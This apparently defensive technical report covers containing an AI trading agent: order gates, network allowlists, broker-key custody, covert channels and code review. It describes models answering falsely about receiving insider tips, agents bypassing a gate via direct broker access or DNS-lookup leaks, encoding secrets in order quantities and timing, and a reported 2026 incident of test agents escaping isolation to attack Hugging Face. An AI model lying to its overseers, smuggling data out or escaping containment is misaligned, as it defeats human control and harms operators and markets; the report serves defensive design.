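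Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the 2023 experiment does not show that the model formed a deceptive aim of its own, because the researchers supplied the role, the goal and the pressure. This is a fair objection to claims about the model's motives, but it matters little to an operator once the agent has bought the shares.

Shkolnikov's own experiments are more useful for deciding how to investigate a suspicious trade. He told two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, their answers were spread over all ten, because the models had not settled on one beforehand. When he put a choice into the text beforehand, they reported it almost every time. An agent asked to explain a past trade may likewise make up the explanation at that point.

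In the trading scenario, the models were asked whether they had received non-public information. When the manager did not already know about the tip, Gemma's preference for the false answer "no" was 33 percentage points higher than when the manager knew, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, ranging from 1 to 25 points for Qwen. Operators should therefore log what the agent reads before each order and not rely on asking it.

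### Collusion without communication

Several agents can cause harm by how they trade together, even when no single agent's behaviour looks wrong. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which speculators receive information about an asset's value and decide how aggressively to trade on it. Goldstein summarises the results in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank. If every speculator trades aggressively, they reduce each other's profits, so a cartel would earn more by holding back.

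The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program keeps a table of the expected payoff of each action in each situation and updates it after each action it tries. It explores less as its estimates improve. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

The trading programs earned collusive profits when noise, meaning random trading by others, was low or high, but not in between. With low noise, each program learned that aggressive trading would push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others, so it held back. With high noise, a few unlucky losses led the programs to give up on aggressive trading too early, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". Both mechanisms made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. According to *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the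 Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, profits in some settings nearly reached those of a full cartel.

In a second study, the three researchers used programs that could also plan ahead. The programs learned to respond to a real rise in an asset's value by pushing its price too high and then letting it fall back, at the expense of traders who follow trends.

Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or intent before they act against collusion. The programs had neither, so it is unclear whether their behaviour would be illegal. Either way, a gate could not detect it, because an order for 50 shares is collusive only compared with the larger order a competitive trader would have placed, and the result also depends on the other firms' programs.

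It is unclear how far this carries over to real markets. Goldstein's results change with the amount of noise, so they could also change with the number of competitors or other features of a real market. He argues that experiments on programs are still more credible than experiments on people, because programs have no awareness of being in a laboratory. Hall cites a Dutch survey in which trading firms mostly used simple statistical models rather than neural networks, but that was in 2024 and may have changed. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) adds that in studies of algorithmic pricing, high profits may come from a better pricing model introduced at the same time, rather than from collusion.

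Researchers can separate these explanations in simulations by making one program lower its price and checking whether the others punish it. Frick (2026) examined such punishments in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, using a more modern learning method in a simulated market with two sellers. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable.

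The example agent is unlikely to learn collusion from its own trades, because it would take ten years to place 50,000 orders and has no payoff table to update. However, its developers could have trained the model in a simulated market. Shared behaviour is a more immediate concern for language-model agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that agents running the same model may make the same mistakes, which then don't cancel out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a simulation in which 400 agents that sold when prices fell nearly doubled a crash the size of the one in 2010. Each agent could have stayed within its own order limits.

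### Surveillance and its errors

Operators can examine sequences of orders afterwards for what the gate can't check. They can look for trades between related accounts, unusual cancellation rates, or purchases shortly before a company's announcement. This requires data that the gate doesn't have, such as account ownership and the log of what the agent read.

A surveillance program misses some violations and flags some lawful trading. As an invented example, suppose that one account in 1,000 is manipulating prices on a given day, and that the program flags 95% of those accounts and 2% of the others. Among 100,000 accounts, it will flag 95 manipulators, miss 5, and flag 1,998 innocent accounts. Fewer than one alert in 20 is correct, so people have to investigate each alert. A proof that the gate never forwards a twenty-first order has no comparable miss rate, because it covers every sequence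 in the model.

The real error rates are hard to measure. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which compares compliance controls for trading agents in simulated markets, acknowledges that it has no external labels showing which trading was manipulative. Without them, one can't count the manipulative trades that a control missed. Error rates can also change when the trader adapts. *The Agentic Regulator* describes a model that learned to spoof a simulated market and to disguise this as legitimate market making, which means continuously offering to buy and sell. A proof about the gate would still hold against such a trader, but only for the rule the proof covers.

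Operators can test a hyperproperty more directly by comparing runs. They could give the agent the same public news in 200 simulated runs, add an invented tip to half of them, and compare how often it buys with and without the tip. One pair of runs would not be enough, because the model's choices are partly random. A clear difference would show that the tip affects the orders. If there is none, the effect may be too small to detect in 200 runs, or it may appear only with a different tip. Hall also wants tests of whether a model values compliance itself or merely avoids getting caught. Operators could vary how likely detection seems and check whether the agent uses the tip more often when detection seems unlikely.

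## Network access and routes that avoid the check

A gate can check only the orders it receives. If the agent obtained the broker key and sent the broker an order for 5,000 shares directly, the proof that the gate forwards at most 20 orders a day would still be correct, because the gate never forwarded that order.

To rule out such a bypass, the operators have to establish complete mediation, which depends on everything the agent can connect to. They can't learn what it can connect to by verifying the gate's code. Tests won't reveal this either if the developers run them with the network disabled, as they did for Vibe-Trading.

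For simplicity, the example system has two machines. The agent machine runs the harness and any code that the model invokes. The gate machine runs the gate and stores the broker key. A firewall filters connections between either machine and the internet. Every order should go from the agent machine to the gate machine, then to the broker.

### The connections a trading agent needs

An agent without any connections would be easy to contain, but it couldn't trade. The example agent needs at least six connections, and an auditor has to answer a different question about each.

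| Connection | What it is for | What the auditor must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Price feed | Current prices of the 50 shares | Does the same service also accept orders? |
| News | Articles about the companies | Can the agent choose which address to request, or post anything? |
| Model provider | Running the language model | Can the provider's servers browse the web or run code for the agent? |
| Name lookup | Turning the name of a website into a numerical address | Does the name server pass on questions about names that are not on the allowlist? |
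| Logging | A record of what the agent read and did | Can the log server reach the internet, and does any program act on the logs? |
| Broker | Placing orders | Does the broker accept orders for this account from anyone but the gate? |

Restricting the agent's network access is harder when the broker supplies the price feed. Robinhood, for example, offers quotes and orders through the same set of tools, so a firewall that lets the agent fetch prices there also lets it reach the order tool.

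Name lookups can carry data. If a name server has no record of a name, it forwards the query to a server chosen by the domain's owner. The owner sees the name, so a program can send the owner data by hiding it there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, could leak secrets this way. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but it mistakenly exempted one that triggers a name lookup. A name server that answers only for permitted names would close this route.

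Most machines also contact outside servers to set their clocks and download updates. A wrong clock could cause the gate to reset its daily counter early, and an update could replace the gate. An auditor should therefore add these connections to the table.

### Allowlists

An allowlist names the permitted network destinations, and the firewall blocks everything else. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of permission rather than exclusion to the network. The list has to be stored outside the agent machine, because a program that took over the machine could change a list stored there.

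Products for running AI agents differ in whether they restrict network access by default. Docker runs an agent in a small virtual machine and blocks outgoing connections unless a policy permits the destination. Deno sells a similar sandbox that lets a program connect to anything until the customer supplies an allowlist. An operator who knows only that a product supports allowlists can't tell whether one is in force.

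An entry on the list of allowed sites can permit more than the operators intend. Docker warns that its default list contains broad wildcards, including one that covers many Google services besides AI models. The firewall must also cover every protocol, because the agent could use any that it leaves unfiltered. Docker's policy governs TCP, the protocol behind most web connections, and Docker blocks two other protocols by default.

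Some routes around the check don't need a forbidden connection. If a Docker customer gives the agent write access to a project folder, the agent can edit scripts that the customer's computer later runs outside the sandbox. Docker also warns that local tool servers run with the permissions of the host computer. Webull's local order server would be one of these, so a sandbox around the agent would not restrict it.

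The largest gap is that an allowlist controls where the agent connects but not what the destination does. A permitted news site may have a public comment page. A permitted cloud service may store files for strangers, or it may fetch other websites on request, which would give the agent indirect access to the rest of the internet. Some model providers offer web search and code execution on their own servers. If the agent can use these tools, their connections start at the provider and bypass the operators' firewall.

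The operators therefore have to study what each permitted destination can do. They have to do so again whenever a destination adds a feature, but they may never hear about the change.

The operators can avoid much of this work by not letting the agent choose addresses. A separate program could download the same list of news feeds every minute and copy the text to the agent machine. The agent would then read the news without sending any requests, but it couldn't look up anything the feeds leave out.

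### Proving which packets can arrive

A firewall with five rules is easy to read, but a large network may have hundreds of thousands of rules, and several devices can together open a path that none of them was meant to open. Researchers have built tools that calculate the combined effect of all the rules. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) treats a packet's header, which contains its addresses and other delivery information, as a string of bits. It models each network device as a function that takes an incoming header and returns the headers the device sends on, or nothing if the device drops the packet.

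The analysis follows whole sets of headers at once. In a simplified example with four-bit headers, x stands for a bit that may be 0 or 1.

- The agent machine can send anything, so the analysis starts with xxxx, which stands for 16 headers.
- The first device forwards only headers of the form 10xx, which leaves four.
- The second forwards only xxx1, which leaves 10x1, or 1001 and 1011.
- The third forwards only 0xxx, which leaves nothing.

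No packet can get through on this path. If the same is true of every path, the analysis has proved that the agent machine cannot send a packet to the destination.

In real packets, the protocol, the two addresses and the two port numbers alone take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers, far too many to try one by one. Kazemian and colleagues tested their tool on Stanford University's backbone network, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries. On a laptop, the tool took 13 seconds to work out which packets could travel from the student dormitories' router to the computer science department's, and the result matched the restrictions the administrators had intended. The tool also found packets that would go round in a loop, caused by the interaction between two parts of the network that each had a mechanism to prevent loops.

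The operators of the trading agent would want to prove that no packets can get from the agent machine to the broker. The proof would ignore what the packets contain, because most network devices ignore it too. It would also describe the network at only one moment, so if an engineer opens the firewall for ten minutes during a repair, a nightly analysis will miss it.

The open-source tool Batfish can check a network change before anyone makes it. It reads the devices' configuration files, simulates how the devices would route traffic, and looks for packets that break a rule. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports that Batfish found many violations in two large university networks. The networks' operators confirmed that most were mistakes and fixed several within a day. Later versions can analyse networks with thousands of devices in minutes, according to *Lessons from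 the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023). However, the results depend on the simulation, and a real router may behave differently.

A customer's network in Amazon's cloud, AWS, consists of software settings, which makes it easier to model. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues) describes Tiros, a tool that combines a formal description of AWS's network components with a snapshot of the customer's settings. A solver then looks for a network path. On 10,000 randomly chosen snapshots, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds.

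Tiros can also answer questions about chains of machines. Under one of its rules, machine A can log in to machine C either directly or by logging in to some machine B that can in turn log in to C. The trading agent's operators need such a rule because the agent machine might have no direct path to the internet but be able to log in to a log server that has one. However, the rule covers only remote logins, so it would not find a program on the log server that forwards incoming messages.

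The hedge fund Bridgewater runs a check based on Tiros before it deploys new network designs. According to Backes and colleagues, the proofs assure "the absence of possible data exfiltration paths", or routes for getting data out. This claim is too strong for a trading firm. Its network must have paths to brokers and data providers, any of which can carry data out, so the proofs can show only that there are no other paths.

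*Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* (Bayless et al.) explains that customers can use the Tiros model through a product called Reachability Analyzer. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists several gaps in the product that matter here. It analyses only IPv4, the older of the two internet address systems, so it would miss a path that uses IPv6. It also doesn't support firewall rules based on lists of domain names, which are the natural way to write an allowlist for news sites. The operators could switch off IPv6 on the agent machine, but they would have to check the domain rules some other way.

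### Custody of the broker key

The broker's servers are on the public internet, and many machines can reach them. The operators can make the network matter less by relying on the broker key. Suppose that

- the broker accepts an order for the account only with a valid key,
- no component except the gate can obtain or use such a key, and
- the gate uses the key only for orders that pass its check.

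Every order the broker accepts has therefore passed the gate. Even if the agent finds a way to contact the broker directly, the broker will refuse its order. The operators now have to verify a claim about one short piece of data instead of a claim about every possible network path.

The first condition fails if the account also accepts orders through the broker's website or app, since an agent that controls a logged-in browser can place orders without the key. The operators should give the trading account no other login if the broker permits this, and otherwise keep every other login away from the agent machine. The argument also doesn't cover an account at a second broker, since orders there don't require the gate's key.

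For the second condition, the operators have to know where copies of the key are. A key may have ended up in backups, log files, chat messages and old configuration files. The operators can ask the broker to cancel every existing key and then create a new one directly on the gate machine, instead of searching for every copy. After that, they need to account only for copies of the new key.

If the key is in a cloud provider's secret store, a solver can check who has permission to read it. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, an Amazon tool that translates an access policy into a formula about who makes a request, what they want to do and which object they want. For the trading system, the solver would look for a request that satisfies

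policy allows it, and action = read, and object = broker key, and requester ≠ gate.

If no such request exists, the policy lets only the gate read the key. The search for a forbidden quantity q uses the same method. Zelkova resolves 99% of queries in under 160 milliseconds.

Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course policy that lets everyone read the course folder but bars students from reading the exam answers. Anyone who is not a student can therefore read the answers, even though the policy looks restrictive. An operator could make the same mistake by giving all programs access to the secret store and then denying the agent access to one key by name. If somebody later stores a new key under a different name, the agent can read it.

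Zelkova analyzes permissions, so it can't detect what a permitted reader does with the key. If the gate writes the key to an error log, the key is no longer secret, even though the policy is still correct.

The second condition includes the words "or use" because an agent can use a key it has never obtained. Docker can keep a key outside the sandbox and have a proxy, a program that relays web requests, add it to the agent's requests on the way out. Deno gives the sandboxed program a placeholder and substitutes the real key only when a request goes to an approved host. Both methods protect well against theft. But if the operators set up the broker key this way, the agent could write any order, including one for 5,000 shares, and the proxy would attach the key without checking the quantity. Only a program that checks the order should be able to attach the broker key.

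### The confinement problem

Even if every order passes the gate, the agent may be able to send information out through the orders themselves. Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which a customer wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that it passes nothing to the program's owner.

Lampson listed ways the program could leak the customer's data anyway. It might write the data to a file or send a message, which the customer could forbid. It might also encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive. Or it might alternate between heavy and light computation, so that another program on the same computer could read the pattern from changes in speed. Lampson called only the last route covert, because a bill is meant to carry some information. In this report, a covert channel is any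 way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, including the choice of quantity in a permitted order.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but a program that may not call any other program is seldom useful. Lampson therefore required the customer to confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. The operators of a trading agent cannot meet this requirement because they have no way to confine a news site, a model provider or a stock exchange.

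Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of the absence of any such influence in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Let w be a sequence of actions by everyone who uses a system, and let p(w) be the same sequence with one user's actions deleted. Let v(w) be what an observer sees. The user does not interfere with the observer if

v(w) = v(p(w)) for every w.

This condition is called noninterference. In other words, the observer can never tell whether the user did anything.

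An agent that trades on a public market is bound to violate a requirement that it have no effect on that market. If the agent buys 100 shares, the market's record contains a trade that would be missing from p(w). The operators installed the agent to make such trades, so they can't impose that requirement.

The operators might settle for a weaker condition, that a certain secret doesn't affect the orders. Like the rule about inside information, this is a hyperproperty. The agent satisfies the condition for the broker key if it never receives any information about the key. The agent is unlikely to satisfy it for the account's holdings. A sensible agent only tries to sell shares that the account holds, so its orders reveal something about those holdings.

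Operators could use information-flow control, which tracks secrets as they move through the system. Each piece of data carries a label such as "confidential", and anything computed from it inherits the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this works badly with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input affected an answer, so the answer has to inherit every label in the input. Once the agent has read the account's confidential holdings, all its later orders count as confidential, and a strict rule would block them all.

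The usual remedy is declassification, in which an authorised rule permits the release of certain information. The order gate is in effect such a rule, because it lets confidential information reach the market as long as it has the form of a permitted order. The operators should therefore at least know how much information can get through.

### How much information 20 orders can carry

The example agent can choose between 10,000 different orders. A choice between 10,000 equally available options carries log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. With 20 orders a day, the limit is

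20 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 266 bits.

The agent could also send fewer than 20 orders, but this option adds less than a thousandth of a bit.

266 bits can hold only 33 characters of ordinary text, but that is enough for a typical strong encryption key, which has 256 bits. If the agent had access to such a key, it could send the whole key in one day of permitted orders. Over 250 trading days, it could send about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes.

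The timing of orders increases the limit. A US trading day has 23,400 seconds, and there are about 10⁶⁹ ways to choose 20 of them. If an observer knows the second in which each order arrived, the choice of times carries another 229 bits, for a total of about 495. The gate could remove most of the timing information by releasing orders only at fixed times, but the agent would then sometimes trade at a worse price.

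These figures are upper bounds. The broker sees every order in full, but an outsider watching the public record sees trades without account names and has to pick out the agent's from everyone else's. To reach these figures, the agent would also have to choose orders to encode a message rather than to make money. If it tried to make its trades look sensible, it could encode fewer bits.

The operators can narrow the channel by permitting only quantities of 50 or 100. That leaves 200 different orders, so each order carries 7.6 bits and the daily total falls to 153 bits. If they instead allowed one order a day from the original 10,000, the total would be 13.3 bits. A daily cap limits the channel but cannot close it. Closing it would mean removing all of the agent's choice about what to send and when, and the agent would then serve no purpose.

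The agent can probably leak more through web requests than through its orders. If it can choose the address of a web page, 100 characters drawn from an alphabet of 64 carry 600 bits in a single request. An operator who worries about leaks should therefore deal with the news connection before rounding order quantities. Keeping secrets off the agent's machine is even better, because the agent can't leak what it hasn't read.

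### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Designers should write explicit rules and enforce them outside the model, at every point where the agent can affect a protected resource. The protection should then hold whether a forbidden action comes from a stranger's instructions, a mistake or the model's own goals.

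The main argument against relying on the model is that persistent attackers have kept finding ways around two defenses: training models to ignore instructions hidden in documents, and using other models to detect such instructions. The paper conjectures that they always will. This is an extrapolation and could be wrong, but operators who enforce their rules outside the model don't need to know whether it is.

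As evidence, the paper analyses 11 real attacks on AI agents to identify which security principles would have stopped them. By its count, all 11 involved a flow of information that the system should have blocked, and three involved a failure of complete mediation. The classification is somewhat loose. For example, one attack is attributed to excessive permissions in the text but not in the summary table. It is also easier to identify a missing principle after an attack than before one.

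The paper acknowledges that its advice is hard to follow. A general assistant gets new tasks all the time, so nobody can write its rules in advance, and a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" has no exact translation into code. A trading agent avoids most of this difficulty for its orders, because the permitted orders have a fixed format and the rules rarely change. The difficulty returns with the news connection because, as the paper notes, nobody can list all safe web addresses.

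Others object that a capable enough agent will find a weakness in whatever confines it. The paper takes this objection seriously because of several incidents in 2026. In the best-known one, OpenAI was running agents in test environments that it meant to be isolated. It learned that the isolation had failed only after the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face made the disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out.

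OpenAI had disabled some of the models' safeguards for the tests, whereas a trading firm's agent would normally keep them. But trading firms tend to know less than OpenAI about containing AI agents, so a firm's belief that its own system is isolated is weak evidence that it is. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall also asks what regulators could use in place of criminal intent if no person is behind a financial crime.

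*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows faulty containment, not that containment itself fails, because the test environments violated several of the paper's principles, including complete mediation. This is true, but one could say the same of any escape, because an agent that gets out has by definition found a path that nobody checked. The reply would be more convincing if somebody had built a system according to the principles and capable agents had failed to get out of it. The paper acknowledges that such systems are difficult to build and validate, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

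The example system is in a better position because its gate is small and its agent needs only a few connections. According to the paper, tightening explicit restrictions can only make them safer, provided that the enforcement works. For example, deleting a news site from the allowlist doesn't open up a new destination. This doesn't extend to rules about secrets, which are hyperproperties.

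## What peer code review finds and misses

Most firms have a second programmer read their code rather than prove it correct. Peer review can find faults that a proof does not cover. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in formally verified systems by reviewing and testing the code.

In 1976, Michael Fagan of IBM introduced the inspection, a formal procedure in which several people meet to go through code together. Most organisations now use a lighter process, according to *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022). A programmer proposes a change, a colleague reads the changed lines on screen when it suits them, and the change is merged into the program once the colleague approves it. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) credits the website GitHub and its "pull requests" (proposed changes) with making this practice popular.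 The lighter process saves time, but Braz and colleagues point out that it drops the structure that kept inspections reliable, so its results are less predictable.

### What to look for in an order gate

Suppose a reviewer receives this version of the example gate:

```
when the program starts:
    count = 0

for each order:
    if symbol is on the list and quantity <= 100 and count < 20:
        send the order to the broker
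        count = count + 1

at midnight:
    count = 0
```

It would work on most days, but it has at least five flaws:

- The quantity has no lower limit, so an order for −500 shares passes.
- A restart sets the count to 0.
- If the program handles two orders at once when the count is 19, both can pass.
- The count goes up only after the order is sent. If the program crashes in between, it never counts that order.
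- Midnight depends on the machine's time zone. On a machine set to Tokyo time, midnight falls in the middle of the US trading day, and the agent could send 40 orders that day.

No line here looks wrong by itself. The flaws are all things the programmer left out, so a reviewer who only asks whether each line makes sense could approve the gate. Reviewers do better to ask at each line what would happen if the program stopped there, if a second order arrived, or if the input were negative, empty or not a number.

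Reviewers who read only the gate's code also cannot find a route that bypasses it. A change to the harness could open one, for example by copying a file that contains the broker key to the agent machine. Operators should therefore have reviewers read the whole gate and every program that handles the key, not only the latest changes.

### How many flaws reviewers find

The missing lower limit closely resembles a flaw that Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* They asked 146 volunteers, most of them working software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The version given to 66 of them accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. The other 80 received code vulnerable to SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets a user enter database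 commands in an ordinary input field.

Of the 80 reviewers, 52 found the SQL injection. Only 14 of the 66 found the unchecked quantity, although both flaws have the same cause and nearly the same fix. Many reviewers said they recognised the SQL injection because it is common. The unchecked quantity has no familiar pattern, so reviewers would have had to work out the attack themselves.

Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked quantity. In all, 45 of 66 people had missed the unchecked quantity both times. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, and eight people said they had mistaken it for the vulnerability, which suggests that finding one flaw can stop people from looking for another.

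The 2022 experiment tested whether better instructions help reviewers find security flaws. 150 people reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote users' sensitive data to an error log, as a badly written gate might log the broker key, and it protected passwords with an outdated method called MD5. Only some participants were told to look for security flaws, and some of those also received a checklist.

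| Instructions | Found the data in the error log | Found the outdated password method |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking reviewers to look for security flaws raised the share found from 12% to 54%. Braz and colleagues report that this made detection eight times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference, even though both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws. The one person who found the error-log flaw without being asked to look for security flaws worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging the kind of data involved.

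Reviewers of an order gate could be asked to find a way to get a forbidden order to the broker. But even reviewers with a clear security task miss a lot. In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

Adding reviewers helps if they work separately. If each has a probability p of finding a flaw, the probability that all n of them miss it is

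(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the ordinary review, a reviewer's chance of finding the unchecked quantity was 14/66, so it would take 13 such reviewers to bring the probability that all of them miss it below 5%. For the error-log flaw, five reviewers would be enough if they had been told to look for security flaws. Without that instruction it would take about 98, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single success.

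These rates may be too low or too high for a trading firm. The participants were reviewing unfamiliar code for strangers, and a firm's own programmers would know the system better and have more reason to care. On the other hand, *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cautions that planted flaws can make detection look better than it is.

Code review still compares well with some automated methods. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of the same web application by reading the code and by using a tool that attacks a running program from outside. Finifter concluded in a presentation of the results that reading the code was more effective, but that the two methods were complementary, each doing better on different kinds of flaws.

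### Review of a running trading agent

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes what reviewers, software checks and a human operator caught in an actual trading agent. The agent, also called AllPath, is a personal one that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which follows live prices but uses no real money. Ordinary code compares market prices with each strategy's trading rules, and every order must pass a gate that caps its value and the number of trades per day. Each night a language model reviews the day and may propose revisions to the strategies.

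Before any change to AllPath's software was merged, an independent reviewer had to try to break it with attacks. Of the 20 items the paper lists from the system's construction and use, the reviewer caught 13 before merging, 6 appeared in operation, and 1 was a design decision that prevents the agent from raising its own level of authority.

One of the 13 flaws was a race, much like the one between two copies of the example gate, that could have executed an order twice. Another involved two pending revisions of the same strategy. If the newer one tightened a stop-loss (a rule to sell when the price falls to a certain level), approving the older one afterwards would have silently undone the change. Zhang argues that a reviewer could find several of these flaws only by making the failure happen. If so, a reviewer of an order gate should test it as well as read its code, by restarting it partway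 through a day and sending it two orders at once.

The software automatically contained three of the six incidents that occurred in operation, and the operator discovered the other three by hand. In one of the three that the operator discovered, all four live strategies had the status "draft", which the program did not monitor, so their stop-losses were inactive for days while every screen showed the strategies as normal. In another, the broker's reply indicated success but had no order number. The program recorded the orders as submitted and used up five one-time trading rules on trades that never happened.

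These incidents would have been hard to find by reading one part of the code at a time. For example, the program was supposed to skip drafts, so the monitoring code probably looked correct. The fault was that nobody could see which strategies it was skipping.

A different kind of error, a mismatch of units, left the position caps in one strategy without effect. The strategy gave its target position as a decimal, with 0.2 meaning 20% of the account, but its rules for further purchases gave the caps in percent. One rule required the position to be below 12, which was always true of a decimal. The language model found the mismatch in its nightly review and proposed a correction, which the operator approved. A check of the file's format could not have found this error, because 12 is a valid number.

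For the first two and a half weeks, the operator decided on every revision that the nightly review proposed, approving four and rejecting two. For the next five weeks, revisions took effect automatically if they passed three checks in code:

- The strategy file must not have changed since the model wrote the proposal.
- The version number must go up.
- The revision may change the strategy's reasoning and rules, but not its authority or status.

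The model proposed 56 revisions in this period, and the checks rejected none. This is very weak evidence that the revisions were good, because the checks did not test whether a rule made sense and other code had already screened the proposals. The operator removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own, after a median of eight days. Zhang points out that a removal does not prove the rule was wrong, since the operator may have had other reasons to restructure a strategy.

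The evidence comes from 7.5 weeks with one operator, who is also the paper's first author, and the account held no real money. The 13 items caught before merging do not give a detection rate. If all six incidents in operation count as flaws the reviewer missed, the reviewer caught 13 of 19, or 68%. Any undiscovered flaws would lower this figure.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Reviewers can use capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, to estimate how many flaws remain in a program. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

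Suppose reviewers A and B separately examine the trading agent's whole software. A finds 12 flaws, B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws, so B seems to find about half of all flaws. B's 10 flaws are then about half of the total, which gives

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together, A and B have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. With 5 shared flaws instead of 6, it would be 7 unfound flaws, and with 7 shared flaws it would be 2.

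The estimate also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the software has 20 flaws that A and B each find about half the time, and another 20 that neither would ever notice. Their lists could be the same as before, so the estimate would still be 4 unfound flaws, but the true number would be 24.

Smaller differences in difficulty have a similar effect. Suppose that there are 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer finds with a probability of 80%, and 20 hard ones, which each finds with a probability of 20%. On average, each reviewer finds 20 flaws and they share 13.6, so the estimated total is about 29 instead of 40. If p is the probability that a reviewer finds a particular flaw, and it is the same for both reviewers, the estimate is approximately

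true total × (mean of p)² / ((mean of p)² + variance of p).

Here the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.09, so the estimate is 40 × 0.25 / 0.34 ≈ 29. The estimate is too low unless all flaws are equally easy to find, which would make the variance zero.

The estimate can be too high if the reviewers have different specialities. If A mostly examines the order counter and B mostly examines how the system handles the broker key, they will find few of the same flaws, even if together they find nearly all of them.

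Capture–recapture is unlikely to be useful for the gate alone, because two people who review a few dozen lines may have no finding in common, and the formula then divides by zero. It doesn't work for AllPath's 20 items either. Before merging, the developers fixed what the reviewer found, so those flaws could not turn up again in operation.

### Why people miss the same flaws

The best-known evidence that some mistakes are hard for many people to avoid comes from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Some engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the majority's output. This works best if the versions fail independently, so the experiment tested whether they do.

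Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests.

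If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two tests eight versions failed at once.

One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. The shared faults involved versions from both universities, so different backgrounds did not prevent such overlaps. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. They also suggest that compilers and tests may tend to catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

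Some supporters of the multi-version approach criticized the experiment. The two researchers respond in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used the same specification, 23 models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the resulting versions, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

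Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had not considered ambiguity a cause of the shared faults in their experiment. Difficulty and ambiguity both matter for an order gate. For example, if the specification says "20 orders a day" without defining a day, two reviewers may both assume the count should reset at midnight on the machine's clock.

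These experiments tested people and models writing programs, but the results plausibly apply to reviewers too, because someone who would forget a case when writing a program could easily fail to notice that it is missing when reading one. For the example gate, the (1 − p)ⁿ calculation may therefore be too optimistic about the flaws that matter most, since a second reviewer adds least when a flaw is hard for everyone to spot.

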